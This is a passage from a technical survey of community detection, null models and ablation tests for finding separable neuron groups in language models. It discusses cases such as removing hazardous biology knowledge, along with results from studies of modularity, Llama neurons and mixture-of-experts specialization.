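An algorithm that maximizes *Q* will merge these cliques in pairs, even though they are about as clear as modules can be. Merging two groups raises *Q* whenever the number of links between them exceeds *d*₁*d*₂/2*m*, the number expected by chance. Here that is 22 × 22 / 660 = 0.73, so a single link is enough. With 20 cliques in the ring, the expected number would be 1.1, and the correct division would score higher. Whether two cliques count as separate therefore depends on the size of the rest of the network.

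If two equal modules have one link between them and one link each to the rest of the graph, the algorithm starts to merge them when each has fewer than roughly √(*m*/2) internal links, where *m* is the total number of links in the graph. For a language model whose graph has 100 million links, the limit is about 7,000. A group of 100 neurons that are all linked to each other has 4,950 internal links, which is below the limit. If this group held the knowledge of how to enhance pathogens and its neighbour held textbook virology, the algorithm would report one module. A researcher who switched off that module would see both abilities disappear and conclude that the hazardous one can't be separated, although cutting a single link would have separated the two. Fortunato and Barthélemy show that modules with more outside links can merge at much larger sizes, up to a quarter of all the links in the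 graph.

The ring example may overstate the danger for graphs made from weights. Good's team took the same cliques and spread the links between them so that every clique had a very weak link to every other. In that graph, merging cliques never raised *Q*. Neural networks are often more like this graph than the ring, because neighbouring layers often have links between nearly all their neurons. A graph that keeps only the strongest links is closer to the ring.

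One remedy is to multiply the chance term in *Q* by an adjustable number. In the ring, any value above 1.36 would keep the cliques separate. But Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011) found in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* that a low value merges small groups and a high value splits large ones. When group sizes vary widely, as with a small hazardous module among large ordinary ones, no single value avoids both errors, even for groups that other methods detect easily.

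Fortunato and Barthélemy suggest looking inside each module for further modules. The method does separate a pair of cliques when it is applied to that pair alone. But it will also divide a module that has no internal structure, for the same reason that it divides random networks, so each new division needs its own null comparison. The n-cut can also merge separate modules, for a simpler reason. If the researcher asks for 12 groups and the network has 30 modules, some groups must contain more than one module.

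### Many divisions with nearly the same score

Even when the correct division has the highest score, the algorithm may return a different one. Good and colleagues show that in a network of *k* equal groups with few links between them, merging two groups lowers *Q* by at most 2/*k*², or 0.005 for 20 groups. There are at least 2^(*k*−1) ways to combine the groups, or 524,288 for 20 groups. Most combinations that merge many groups score badly, but a great many involve only one or two mergers and score almost as well as the best division. The problem grows with the number of modules, so it is worst in highly modular networks.

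This is even harder when modules contain smaller modules. Fortunato (2009) notes in *Community detection in graphs* that real networks usually have such a hierarchy. In an AI model, a module for pathogen enhancement might sit inside one for virology, which might itself sit inside one for biology. If two modules each consist of two halves, swapping halves between them may hardly change *Q*.

The alternative divisions can disagree even about the largest groups. Good's team found this in the network of chemical reactions of the bacterium *Treponema pallidum*, which has 482 nodes. They merged all but the nine largest groups in each high-scoring division and measured how much closer the divisions became. The average distance between them fell by only 0.05%, compared with 13% for a random network with the same degrees.

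A researcher should therefore run the algorithm many times and see which neurons it nearly always groups together. A group that appears in one run out of ten is a poor candidate for deletion. But consistency alone isn't enough, because a random network has the same accidental links on every run and can also produce fairly consistent groups.

### Inferring groups instead of searching for them

Maximizing *Q* describes a network by finding groups with many internal links, however those links arose. Sometimes a description is enough. For example, an engineer dividing a circuit between two chips wants few wires between them and doesn't care why the circuit looks as it does. But someone who would reject a claimed module if its links turned out to be random needs a method that can distinguish structure from noise.

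Inferential methods start from a model of how groups could have produced the links. In the most common one, the stochastic block model, the probability of a link between two nodes depends only on which groups they belong to. These methods look for the groups that give the shortest complete description of the network. More groups make the links easier to describe, but specifying those groups adds to the description's length.

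Suppose a network has 20 nodes and 40 links. Listing which of the 190 possible pairs have links takes about 137 bits. If we divide the nodes into two groups of ten, recording each node's group takes 20 bits, and recording how many links lie inside the groups takes about 5 more. If 36 links are inside the groups and 4 are between them, the full description takes 131 bits, which is shorter than 137, so the method selects the two groups. If 30 are inside and 10 are between, it takes 148 bits, so the method selects a single group. This second division still has a *Q* of 0.25 when the two groups have equal total degree, and a search through a random network could easily find a similar division.

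Fitting a block model is a better default than maximizing *Q* when the aim is explanation, but it has limits. The simplest version can't detect groups much smaller than the square root of the number of nodes, which is 1,000 neurons in a network of a million. Versions that arrange groups in a hierarchy reduce this limit to roughly the logarithm of the number of nodes, or a few dozen at most. The computations are approximate and become difficult for very large networks. Because block models group nodes that connect in similar ways, the first groups they find in a layered network may just be the layers, unless the researcher builds the layers into the model.

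### Chance and common causes in co-activation

Graphs made from activations or attributions need extra care, because two units that are each often active or important will often coincide by chance. Suppose neuron A is important on 20% of a million prompts and neuron B on 10%. If they are unrelated, both should be important on about 20,000 prompts (2%), with a standard deviation of √(1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 140, or 120 if the null model fixes each neuron's total exactly. A graph based on raw counts would give A and B a link of strength 20,000, even though chance explains all of it. It would give a link of only 1,000 to two rarer neurons that are important on exactly the same 1,000 prompts. The strength of a link should therefore be measured relative to the count expected by chance.

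Statistical significance isn't enough to decide which links to keep. A count of 20,500 is 3.6 standard deviations above the count expected by chance, but only 2.5% higher. A layer of 10,000 neurons has 50 million pairs, and about 9,000 of them would have counts this far above expectation even if all the neurons were independent.

Rare subjects pose the opposite problem. Say the million prompts include 100 about enhancing pathogens. A and B would both be important on two of these by chance. If they are both important on all 100, the excess is 98, less than one standard deviation of the overall count. So a general sample of prompts can hide a perfect association on the hazardous subject. The researcher needs a sample with far more hazardous text, plus ordinary text on related subjects for comparison.

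Two neurons can also coincide more often than chance because they respond to the same kind of prompt. Suppose half the million prompts contain computer code, and A and B are important only on those, A on 40% of them and B on 20%. Their overall rates are still 20% and 10%. If they are independent within the code prompts, they coincide 500,000 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 40,000 times, which is 143 standard deviations above the simple null. The excess arises only because both neurons respond to code. Shuffling each neuron's record separately within the code prompts and within the rest removes this excess.

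The researcher has to decide which common causes to control for. Prompt length, language and format are usually nuisances, but the subject may not be. If a module consists of neurons that are important on virology, shuffling within virology prompts preserves the pattern that defines it, so the test will not detect it. Shuffling this way only tests whether the neurons are important on the same prompts even more often than their shared subject would predict.

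### Why correlations need their own null model

Researchers often replace counts with correlations, which run from −1 to 1, and feed the table of correlations to an algorithm made for ordinary networks. *Introduction to correlation networks* (2023) warns against comparing such a table with a random network, because its entries depend on each other. If neurons A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, then A and C must have a correlation of at least 0.62, so triangles of strong links appear automatically. A null model that scrambles the links freely destroys these triangles, which makes ordinary correlations look unusually clustered by comparison.

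MacMahon and Garlaschelli worked out what happens to *Q*. With correlations as link strengths, the configuration model's formula gives the expected correlation of two units as the product of their correlations with the total activity of the whole system. For unrelated units the right value is zero. Take 80 neurons that always behave identically and another 20 that do the same, with no correlation between the two groups. The formula gives these expected values:

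| Pair of neurons | Actual correlation | Expected by the formula | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the group of 80 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Both in the group of 20 | 1 | 0.06 | 0 |
| One in each | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |

The same perfect correlation contributes 0.06 to the score in the large group and 0.94 in the small one. The correct division still scores highest in this clean case, but MacMahon and Garlaschelli show that the formula biases the search, most strongly when group sizes are moderately to very unequal.

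Their alternative uses the eigenvalues of the correlation table. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the total variation lies along one pattern of joint activity, and the average is 1. If *N* independent units are observed *T* times, nearly all eigenvalues should, by random matrix theory, fall between (1 − √(*N*/*T*))² and (1 + √(*N*/*T*))². Eigenvalues above this range indicate real structure. For 445 American stocks over 2,500 days, the upper limit is about 2, but the largest eigenvalue was about 175, or 39% of all the variation. It reflects market-wide movement that raises and lowers all stocks together. MacMahon and Garlaschelli remove both this common movement and the part within the random range, then look for groups in what remains. The groups they found only partly matched the companies' industries.

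For 10,000 neurons and a million independent observations, the upper limit is 1.21. But neighbouring tokens in a text are far from independent. If the million tokens carry only as much information as 100,000 independent observations, the limit is 1.73, and a researcher who used 1.21 would mistake noise for structure.

Not every system has an equivalent of the market, either. *Null Models for Community Detection in Spatially-Embedded, Temporal Networks* (2014) applied the approach to dengue fever records and could not identify one pattern as the common movement, so it removed only the random part. It also tried null models that accounted for location, but these often left a single large community. A null model that accounts for layers could have a similar effect in a neural network.

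The choice of null model can reverse the conclusion. *Configuration model for correlation matrices preserving the node strength* (2018) tested several null models on tables generated to contain no communities beyond what each unit's overall correlation implies. With one, these tables had significant communities for every data set, so the paper rejected it as unsuitable. With one of MacMahon and Garlaschelli's null models, none of the five real data sets had significant communities.

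### What each null model leaves open

The more features a null model keeps, the fewer innocent explanations remain for a high score:

| Null model | What it keeps | False finding still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Random graph | Number of nodes and links | A few very well-connected neurons look like the centres of modules |
| Configuration model | Each node's degree | Blocks of neighbouring layers look like modules |
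| Shuffling weights within each layer | Layers and the distribution of weights in each | Differences in neurons' overall strength look like grouping |
| Shuffling within layers while keeping each neuron's total strength | Layers and degree | Real groups of connections look like separate capabilities |
| Shuffling each neuron's record across all prompts | How often each neuron is active or important | Neurons that respond to the same language or format look like a module |
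| Shuffling each record within prompt topics | How often each neuron is active or important on each topic | Neurons that share a finer subtopic or a style look like a module |

A null model that keeps the structure of interest can't reveal it, so the strictest null model isn't always the best. For a claim about weights, a sensible null model keeps the layers and each neuron's total connection strength. For a claim about co-activation, a sensible one keeps activity rates within each language and format but not within the hazardous subject. Repeating the co-activation test within broad subjects such as biology then shows how much of the result remains.

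Researchers can check the whole procedure with two controls. The first is to run it on shuffled data, where it should report a module no more often than the chosen error rate. The second is to plant a module, for example by strengthening the links among 50 randomly chosen neurons, and check that the procedure recovers them. If it misses the planted module, its failure to find a hazardous module of that size is not evidence that none exists. If a sensitive test finds no module, removal may still be possible, because a separable region need not be a cluster.

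### Comparing groups with subjects

A natural way to find out what the groups do is to compare them with labels, such as the subject on which each neuron is most active. Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, explain why we can learn little from a poor match. The labels may have nothing to do with the links, or the groups may reflect a different aspect of the network. There may also be no groups to find, or the algorithm may have missed them. In the chemistry-and-cookery network described earlier, the two groups were real but didn't match subjects, because each handled one half of every question.

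*Community detection in networks* (2014) compared the output of popular algorithms with known categories in a collection of real networks and found that none of the algorithms matched the categories well.

A good match is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a network can have several good divisions. Peel's team discusses a karate club whose 34 members split into two factions after a dispute. Researchers have long treated the factions as the right answer when testing algorithms. But a basic block model fits the friendships better when it divides the members into leaders and followers, while a version that allows for differences in how many friends each member has favours a division closer to the factions. Someone who knew only who the club's officers were would have preferred the leader-follower division. The team also proves that the links alone can't determine which groups produced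 them, since different groups and processes can lead to the same network.

Testing directly whether the labels are related to the links is more informative. Peel's team does this by measuring how many bits it takes to describe the network when the labels serve as groups, and comparing the result with shuffled labels. In a language model, a positive result would show that neurons active on virology connect with each other differently than neurons in general do. It would not show whether the model needs those neurons for virology, or whether it needs them for anything else. A researcher can find that out only by switching them off.

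## What null-model tests have found in neural networks

Since 2020, researchers have run null-model tests on image classifiers and language models. They have often found more grouping than chance would produce, but the groups rarely correspond to a broad subject such as virology.

### Clusters in image classifiers

*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* describes an early test. The team trained ten small classifiers on each of three image collections and pruned 90% of their weights. They then divided each network into four groups and compared its n-cut with those of 320 copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer:

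| Image collection | Networks that beat all 320 shuffles | Average n-cut | Average n-cut after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10 of 10 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 7 of 10 | 2.00 | 2.04 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 1 of 10 | 2.06 | 2.00 |

With four groups, an n-cut of 2.00 means on average half of each group's connection strength leads outside the group. For the Fashion-MNIST networks, this share was 47%, compared with 50% after shuffling. The difference is statistically clear but small, and the paper calls the trained networks "rather monolithic". Five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks were less clustered than any of their shuffled versions.

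The clusters also need not reflect anything meaningful in the data. The team trained some networks on randomly labeled images of random noise, which have no subjects for clusters to correspond to. The networks that memorized the labels were all more clusterable than their shuffled versions, and their average n-cut was 1.88, the same as for networks trained on Fashion-MNIST.

Filan and colleagues later extended the test to larger networks and 12 groups. Six well-known classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, were all more clustered than 99 of 100 shuffles. But a mid-sized network trained on CIFAR-10 usually failed the test unless the team had both pruned it and trained it with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step.

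The same paper tested whether clusters form when a task has separable parts. Some networks were trained to add two digits shown side by side, which rewards processing each digit separately. Relative to their shuffled versions, these networks were more clustered than networks shown two copies of the same digit. Training on a simple mixture of two image collections, which is closer to learning two subjects, gave ambiguous results.

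Shuffling weights within layers doesn't preserve each neuron's total connection strength. The 2020 paper partly addresses this with a second null model that shuffles only the nonzero weights, which preserves each neuron's number of connections. The paper's networks were still more clustered than these shuffled versions, but this null model doesn't preserve total connection strength either.

*Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) grouped the neurons in each of 249 small digit classifiers by similarity instead of by connections. It used eight measures of similarity, four based on how neurons respond to the input and four on how they affect the output. For each measure, the team searched for the grouping with the highest modularity score. Measures of the same type usually produced similar groupings, but the input-based groupings mostly differed from the output-based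 ones.

If this is also true of language models, the neurons that respond to text about pathogens may not be the ones that determine the model's answers about pathogens. Anyone trying to remove those answers should probably start with an output-based measure.

Lange's team also found that dropout raised the modularity score because it made neurons within a group behave almost identically. This may be why dropout increased clustering in Filan's networks. Such a group is easier to find, but its function may survive if a developer misses a few of its neurons. The team compared its scores with those of 500 untrained networks. It doubts that the null model built into the score, which was designed for random links, is the right one for similar neurons.

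### Large blocks of Llama

In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) looked for groups of whole weight matrices in three related language models: Llama, Llama-Chat and Vicuna. Each matrix had more than ten million weights.

They had ChatGPT label each question in 174 multiple-choice datasets with the cognitive skills it required, chosen from a list of 53. They then pruned the model separately for each dataset and recorded how much of each matrix survived. They used the labels and pruning results to build two graphs, one linking matrices that mattered for similar skills and the other linking skills that depended on similar matrices. They divided both graphs into groups with the Louvain algorithm, a popular method for maximizing modularity.

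The groups of skills did not match the standard psychological categories of memory, executive function, language and social cognition. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the scores ranged from about −0.05 to 0.08. But the groups of matrices differed in their mix of skills, so the matrices may be specialized in a way that these categories don't capture. Some of the labels, such as auditory processing speed, suit a text model poorly.

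The team also fine-tuned only the group of matrices whose skills best matched a dataset. This was not clearly more accurate than fine-tuning an equal number of random matrices, and fine-tuning all the matrices worked best. But the "random" matrices were a demanding baseline, because each was the same type as the matrix it replaced and only one or two layers away, so it may have had a similar function. Fine-tuning also shows where a model can learn a skill, but removing those parts would not necessarily destroy the skill.

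### Small groups of neurons in Llama

A hazardous module could be far smaller than a weight matrix. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for groups of single neurons in the MLPs of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They ran the model on ten million prompts, mainly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. For each prompt, they estimated each neuron's influence on the predicted next token by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the token's log-probability changed with that activation. They recorded the five most influential neurons in each layer.
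2. They linked neurons that were often influential on the same prompts. To correct for popularity, they measured each link by how many standard deviations the shared count was above the count expected from the two neurons' overall frequencies. They kept links of at least 8 standard deviations.
3. They divided the graph with the Leiden algorithm at six resolutions, from coarse to fine, and kept groups of up to 128 neurons. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which were influential on more than a fifth of prompts.
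4. They tested the groups on about ten million new prompts by switching neurons off.

The tests use KL divergence, which measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change. If the model is certain of a word and switching off some neurons halves that word's probability, the divergence is about 0.7. A group explains the contribution of a set of layers to a prediction if it passes three tests in those layers:

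- Necessity: switching off the group causes a divergence of at least 0.7.
- Layer necessity: switching off all MLP neurons except the "always on" ones also causes a divergence of at least 0.7, so the layers matter for this prediction.
- Sufficiency: switching off everything except the group and the "always on" neurons causes a divergence of at most 0.2.

Some group explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of the new prompts, at least four layers on 8.7%, and at least twelve layers on 3.3%. Groups of at most 16 neurons explained at least one layer on 6.7% of prompts.

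The team built a null model by swapping neurons between groups within each layer, which preserved each group's size and layers and each neuron's frequency. In a smaller run, the real groups explained 9.9% of prompts and the shuffled groups explained 2.9%, so most of the coverage depends on which neurons are grouped together. But neither the null model nor the three tests measure what else the network loses when a group is switched off, so a group that passes isn't necessarily separable.

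#### Six neurons for the word "an"

One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. The model continues "Diagnostic services play an" with "essential", but with the six neurons switched off, its top prediction is "crucial".

Shilov and colleagues sampled 8,000 prompts that end in "an". Switching off the six neurons caused a median divergence of 4.99, while switching off six random neurons usually had almost no effect. When the team kept only those six and four "always on" neurons, out of 86,016 MLP neurons in the six layers, the median divergence was 0.053.

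The team then took this reduced version of the model and removed different combinations of the six neurons, using 100 prompts on which the group had passed the tests:

| Neurons remaining from the group | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Four, without those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Three, without those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
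| None | 4.56 |

Someone who switched off one neuron at a time would conclude that none of the six mattered. Other groups are less redundant. In a group that copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

#### What the groups do

Shilov and colleagues had a language model classify the groups found at one of the six resolutions. Groups that complete common phrases, such as "each other", accounted for 31% of the prompts explained at this resolution. Groups that hold back words the studied model would otherwise predict too often accounted for 20%, formatting groups for 19% and grammar groups for 15%. Groups that promote the vocabulary of a topic, such as football or abstract algebra, accounted for only 3%, as did retrieval and computation groups, which include factual recall, copying from the prompt and arithmetic. Since groups at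 this resolution explained only 5.7% of all prompts, retrieval and computation groups explained fewer than 0.2% of all prompts.

These low figures don't prove that factual knowledge is spread out. The team measured and switched off neurons only at the last token of each prompt, so it would miss neurons that retrieve a fact earlier, for instance when the model reads a virus's name. At each resolution, a neuron also belongs to just one group, even if it has several functions.

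### Whether experts specialize by subject

Mixture-of-experts models are already divided into parts called experts, so a developer might hope that one expert has learned biology and another law. Developers can also add experts to hold hazardous knowledge, but the studies below examine whether experts specialize during ordinary training.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, found that models mostly use the same experts for different subjects. They sorted the MMLU questions into nine fields, including a biomedical one that contains virology, and compared the experts that three models used most for each field. In OLMoE, which activates 8 of 64 experts per layer for each token, two fields shared on average between seven and eight of their top eight experts. Two random sets of eight would share one on average. However, by default the team recorded routing only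 at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice questions usually end in the same few words, such as "Answer:", so the shared format may explain much of the overlap.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, show why format could matter so much. A router computes its scores by multiplying a token's activations by a fixed matrix, so tokens with similar activations go to similar experts, whatever the source of that similarity. They also found that prompts on unrelated subjects can activate nearly the same experts while the model reads them, but different experts once it starts to write. A search for hazardous experts should therefore record the routing both while the model reads the question and while it answers.

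Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, found that experts do specialize, but in much narrower things than subjects. They divided the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters of related words and measured how far each expert's mix of words differed from the average for its layer. Experts that process few tokens can look specialized by chance, so the researchers compared each expert with a simulated one that received the same number of random tokens. In the late layers of OLMoE, the words that experts promoted looked far more specialized with 5,000 clusters than with 10. The researchers describe one expert that closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another that completes the names of Iranian districts.

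Part of this gap is automatic, because splitting a cluster can reveal differences in an expert's mix of words but can't hide any. The simulated experts correct for small samples but not for this effect, so the gap is weaker evidence against broad specialists than it looks, though the examples are persuasive.

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) measured how varied a single expert's specialties are. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into more interpretable features, to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert, then sorted the features into about 50 topics. An expert's 20 features would fall under one topic if it handled a single subject, and under about 16.6 if the features were random. On average, they fell under 11.3 topics in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, each measured in one late layer.

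The random figure assumes that all 50 topics contain equally many features. If five large topics contained half of the features, 20 random features would cover only about 13.4 topics, so the experts may be even less coherent than the comparison suggests. Lasy and colleagues argue that unrelated topics can share an expert with little downside because they rarely come up together. If so, deleting an expert to remove one topic would damage several others, and tests on closely related subjects might not reveal the damage.

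#### Neurons within experts

A subject may have its own neurons even if it has no expert of its own. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied six models and nine sets of text, covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. For each set, they selected the 6.25% of neurons in each layer that contributed most to the layer's output. Selections from two samples of the same set shared 58–74% of their neurons. Selections for different sets shared 15–24%, and random selections would share about 6%.

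Two selections from the same few experts will overlap more than 6% by chance. If both lay entirely within the same tenth of the experts, the chance overlap would be 62.5%. The team therefore calculated the overlap expected from picking the same number of neurons at random from each expert. The actual overlap was 22–40 percentage points higher on average, so a subject tends to use particular neurons within its experts.

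Format also explains part of this result. Some subjects had one set of multiple-choice questions and another of free text. Averaged over several selection sizes, samples in the same format shared 61–67% of their neurons, while samples on the same subject in different formats shared 35%. The 35% is still higher than the overlap between different sets, so subject seems to matter, but less than the headline figures suggest.

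These neurons would also be hard to remove by deleting experts. Only 28–40% of the neurons selected for a given set were selected for that set alone. The experts that held more than their expected share of these distinctive neurons made up 13–23% of each layer on average. Deleting all of those experts would still miss 17–34% of the distinctive neurons, and would also remove whatever else those experts did.

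An expert that the router often selects for a subject may not be necessary for the model's performance on that subject. *What Gets Activated* (2026) therefore distinguishes "domain experts", which the router selects more often for a subject, from "driver experts", which change performance on the subject when perturbed.

### What to expect for hazardous knowledge

None of these studies looked for hazardous knowledge. The closest material was the medical text that Zhou and colleagues used and the virology questions that Wang, Xu and colleagues included in their biomedical field. On this evidence, an ordinary model probably doesn't have an expert devoted to making pathogens more dangerous. A small group of neurons might have that role, but these studies didn't test for one.

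Hazardous knowledge is likely to be harder to separate than the subjects in these experiments. Medicine and computer code differ in vocabulary, format and purpose, yet the neurons involved in each overlap more than chance would predict. Pathogen enhancement and vaccine research share most of their vocabulary and many of their facts. If similar activations lead to similar experts, these two subjects should overlap much more than medicine and code do.

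Hazardous knowledge is also rare in ordinary text. Shilov and colleagues speculate that models form small groups of neurons for computations that are frequent and require precise answers, such as grammatical agreement. If so, rarely used hazardous knowledge is less likely to have its own group. But their method also finds frequent behaviours more easily, so its results can't show whether rare behaviours lack such groups or are just harder to detect.

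The number of hazardous prompts the method needs depends on what else the neurons do. In the study of Llama-3.1-8B, the team recorded five of the 14,336 neurons in each layer per prompt, so the average neuron was recorded on about 3,500 of the ten million prompts. Two unrelated neurons recorded that often would be recorded together on about one prompt by chance, and about ten shared prompts would be enough to reach the threshold of 8 standard deviations for a link. But if each neuron were recorded on 1% of prompts because it was also used for common tasks, the two would share about 1,000 prompts by chance. Reaching the threshold would then take about 250 more, and a general sample of web text may not contain that many prompts about enhancing pathogens.

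A researcher could add such prompts, as Shilov's team added extra code and quiz questions. If a group of neurons then passed the three tests on the hazardous prompts, the researcher would still need to switch the group off on prompts about textbook virology and vaccine research, because the neurons might be just as necessary there.

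## Testing a region by switching it off

The most direct way to find out whether a region can be separated from the rest of a model is to ablate it and measure what the model loses. Researchers look for three properties:

- Necessity: without the region, the model loses the capability.
- Specificity: without the region, the model keeps nearly everything else.
- Sufficiency: the region can support the capability when comparable parts of the model are off.

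Whether a capability can be removed by deleting a region depends on whether the region is necessary for that capability and specific to it. Testing for sufficiency helps check necessity, because if two separate regions are each sufficient, deleting one leaves the capability intact.

### The procedure

1. Split the questions into two halves. Use one half to choose the region and the other for every later measurement.
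2. Ablate the region and record the losses on the target, its near neighbours and the distant controls.
3. Do the same with many random regions that match the candidate in size, layer and activity.
4. Switch off comparable parts outside the region and check whether the capability survives.
5. Ablate parts of the region separately, then enlarge the region, to look for redundancy.

The split matters because a search through many regions will find some that look important by luck. Suppose a researcher tries 1,000 regions on 200 questions, and none of the regions matters. Each ablation changes 20 answers at random, for better or worse. This typically moves the score by about 2 percentage points, but the largest drop among the 1,000 ablations will usually be about 7. On new questions, ablating that same region would not change the score on average.

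To match a random comparison region to the candidate region's activity, the researcher can sort each layer's neurons into ten groups by average activation, then pick a random neuron from the same layer and group for each neuron in the candidate region. Without this step, switching off a region of highly active neurons would do more damage than switching off a random region of mostly less active ones, whatever the highly active neurons were for.

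The fourth step can't be followed literally, because a model with everything else switched off couldn't process the question. A practical version leaves on the attention heads and the neurons needed to process almost all text, as Shilov and colleagues did with their "always on" neurons.

### An invented example

Suppose a search has found a region that may hold hazardous biology knowledge. The researcher ablates it and gets these results on four-option questions not used in the search. All the numbers are made up.

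| Test | Before (%) | After (%) | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 70 | 45 | 25/45 = 56% |
| General biology | 75 | 52 | 23/50 = 46% |
| History | 68 | 66 | 2/43 = 5% |

The last column leaves out the 25 points that guessing would earn. The model therefore started only 45 points above chance on hazardous biology, and it lost 25 of those points.

The researcher then ablates 199 matched random regions, one at a time, and in three cases the hazardous score falls by at least 25 points. The formula used for shuffled networks gives *p* = (3 + 1)/(199 + 1) = 0.02. The region therefore matters more for hazardous biology than nearly all comparable regions.

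But the effect is not specific to hazardous biology. The model lost almost as much of its general biology ability, so the region seems to support biology as a whole. Even the small difference between 56% and 46% may not be real, because with 400 questions in each test, its margin of error would be roughly 15 percentage points. Deleting the region would remove nearly half of the model's general biology ability and still leave its hazardous biology score 20 points above chance.

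The next step is to split the region into halves. The drop of 25 points could come about in several ways:

| Switched off | Loss if the halves are redundant | Loss if they add up | Loss if one half does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 2 | 12 | 25 |
| Second half | 3 | 13 | 0 |
| Both | 25 | 25 | 25 |

If the halves are redundant, like the six neurons for "an" in Llama, a researcher who found only one half would see a loss of 2 or 3 points and reject a region that matters. If switching off one half causes the whole loss, the other half can be left on, which may save some of the general biology. Enlarging the region tests for redundant copies outside it. If the hazardous score keeps falling while the general biology score holds steady, the original region was too small.

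### What to put in the region's place

Setting a neuron to zero does not always switch it off, because its usual activation may already be close to zero. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that English-specific neurons had average activations within about half a standard deviation of zero on English text, so setting them to zero changed very little. Their averages on other languages were about 1.5 standard deviations from their English averages, so replacing their activations with the other-language averages was a much stronger intervention.

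The same could happen with neurons that are inactive on hazardous text but active elsewhere. A researcher who finds no damage from zeroing should repeat the test, setting each neuron to its average activation on ordinary text instead.

### Better controls than random regions

Ablating a candidate region can do more damage than ablating any random region just because the candidate contains a few neurons that the model needs for everything. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes such "keystone" neurons, whose ablation makes a language model collapse. Ablating random neurons from the same kinds of module did only limited damage. Ablating neurons with unusually large weights degraded performance, but that damage was also limited. If a candidate region for hazardous biology included keystone neurons, it would easily pass the comparison with random regions. Distant controls such as history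 would reveal the problem, because performance on them would fall too.

For a stricter control, *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) recommends varying how much of the model is ablated and comparing ablations that degrade general language modelling equally. In the invented example, the researcher could enlarge the random regions until ablating them also lowers the history score by 2 points, then compare the drops in the hazardous biology score.

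Another good control is a region that the same search found for a different task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used this control on five models and six tasks, including addition and school science questions. They studied circuits, which are sets of connected parts that supposedly carry out a task. For each of 1,000 examples, they estimated which 10% of the model's parts most influenced the answer. A task's circuit was the set of parts selected for at least half of its examples. They then ablated the circuit and measured accuracy on 200 other examples.

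When the parts were attention heads and whole MLPs, ablating a task's circuit usually did more harm than ablating a random set of the same size and composition. But ablating another task's circuit did nearly as much harm, with a difference of only 0.7 percentage points using one method of estimating influence and 5.4 using another. The circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLPs. With only the random control, most of the tasks would have appeared to have regions of their own.

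Circuits made of single neurons had the opposite problem. They were specific, since removing a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task far more than removing another task's circuit did. But the neurons that recurred across a task's examples made up only about 4% of the neurons selected as influential for any one example. In a model with 229,376 MLP neurons, about 22,900 would be selected for each example, and only about 900 of those would belong to the task's circuit. If the same is true of hazardous questions, a region chosen because it matters for many of them will miss most of the neurons that matter for each one.

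Li and Subramani also found that the choice of method affected the result more than the choice of task did. On a scale where 1 means identical, the circuits that the two methods produced for the same task overlapped by 0.23 at the level of heads and MLPs, while the circuits that one method produced for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

### Formal tests of circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the informal requirements for a circuit into statistical tests. Three of the tests are strict:

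- Equivalence: the circuit alone should do as well as the full model. On random prompts, each should outscore the other about half the time, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points.
- Independence: once the circuit is knocked out, the scores of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
- Minimality: every link in the circuit should matter. The team added random paths to the circuit and checked whether removing an original link did more than removing one of the added links.

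The tests covered six published circuits. Two came from small transformers built by translating a program directly into weights, so their true circuits were known. Researchers had found the other four in trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hard-coded circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence (induction) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
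| Predicting variable names in code documentation (docstring) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Naming the recipient in "John gave an apple to" (indirect object) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year than the one given (greater-than) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The independence test is the most relevant to removal. Three of the four circuits from trained models failed it, so knocking out those circuits left behind some information relevant to the task. The one that passed came from a toy model. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because a test with too little data will miss a relationship that exists, and the team did not measure how often this happens.

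The strict tests are hard to pass, so the team added a looser one for necessity. A circuit passes if removing it does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size in at least 90% of comparisons. All four circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model, but the docstring circuit failed when they came from the whole model. A random circuit drawn from the whole model can include some of the candidate's own links, and losing a few of those may be enough to break the task. Researchers should therefore report which part of the model they drew their random regions from.

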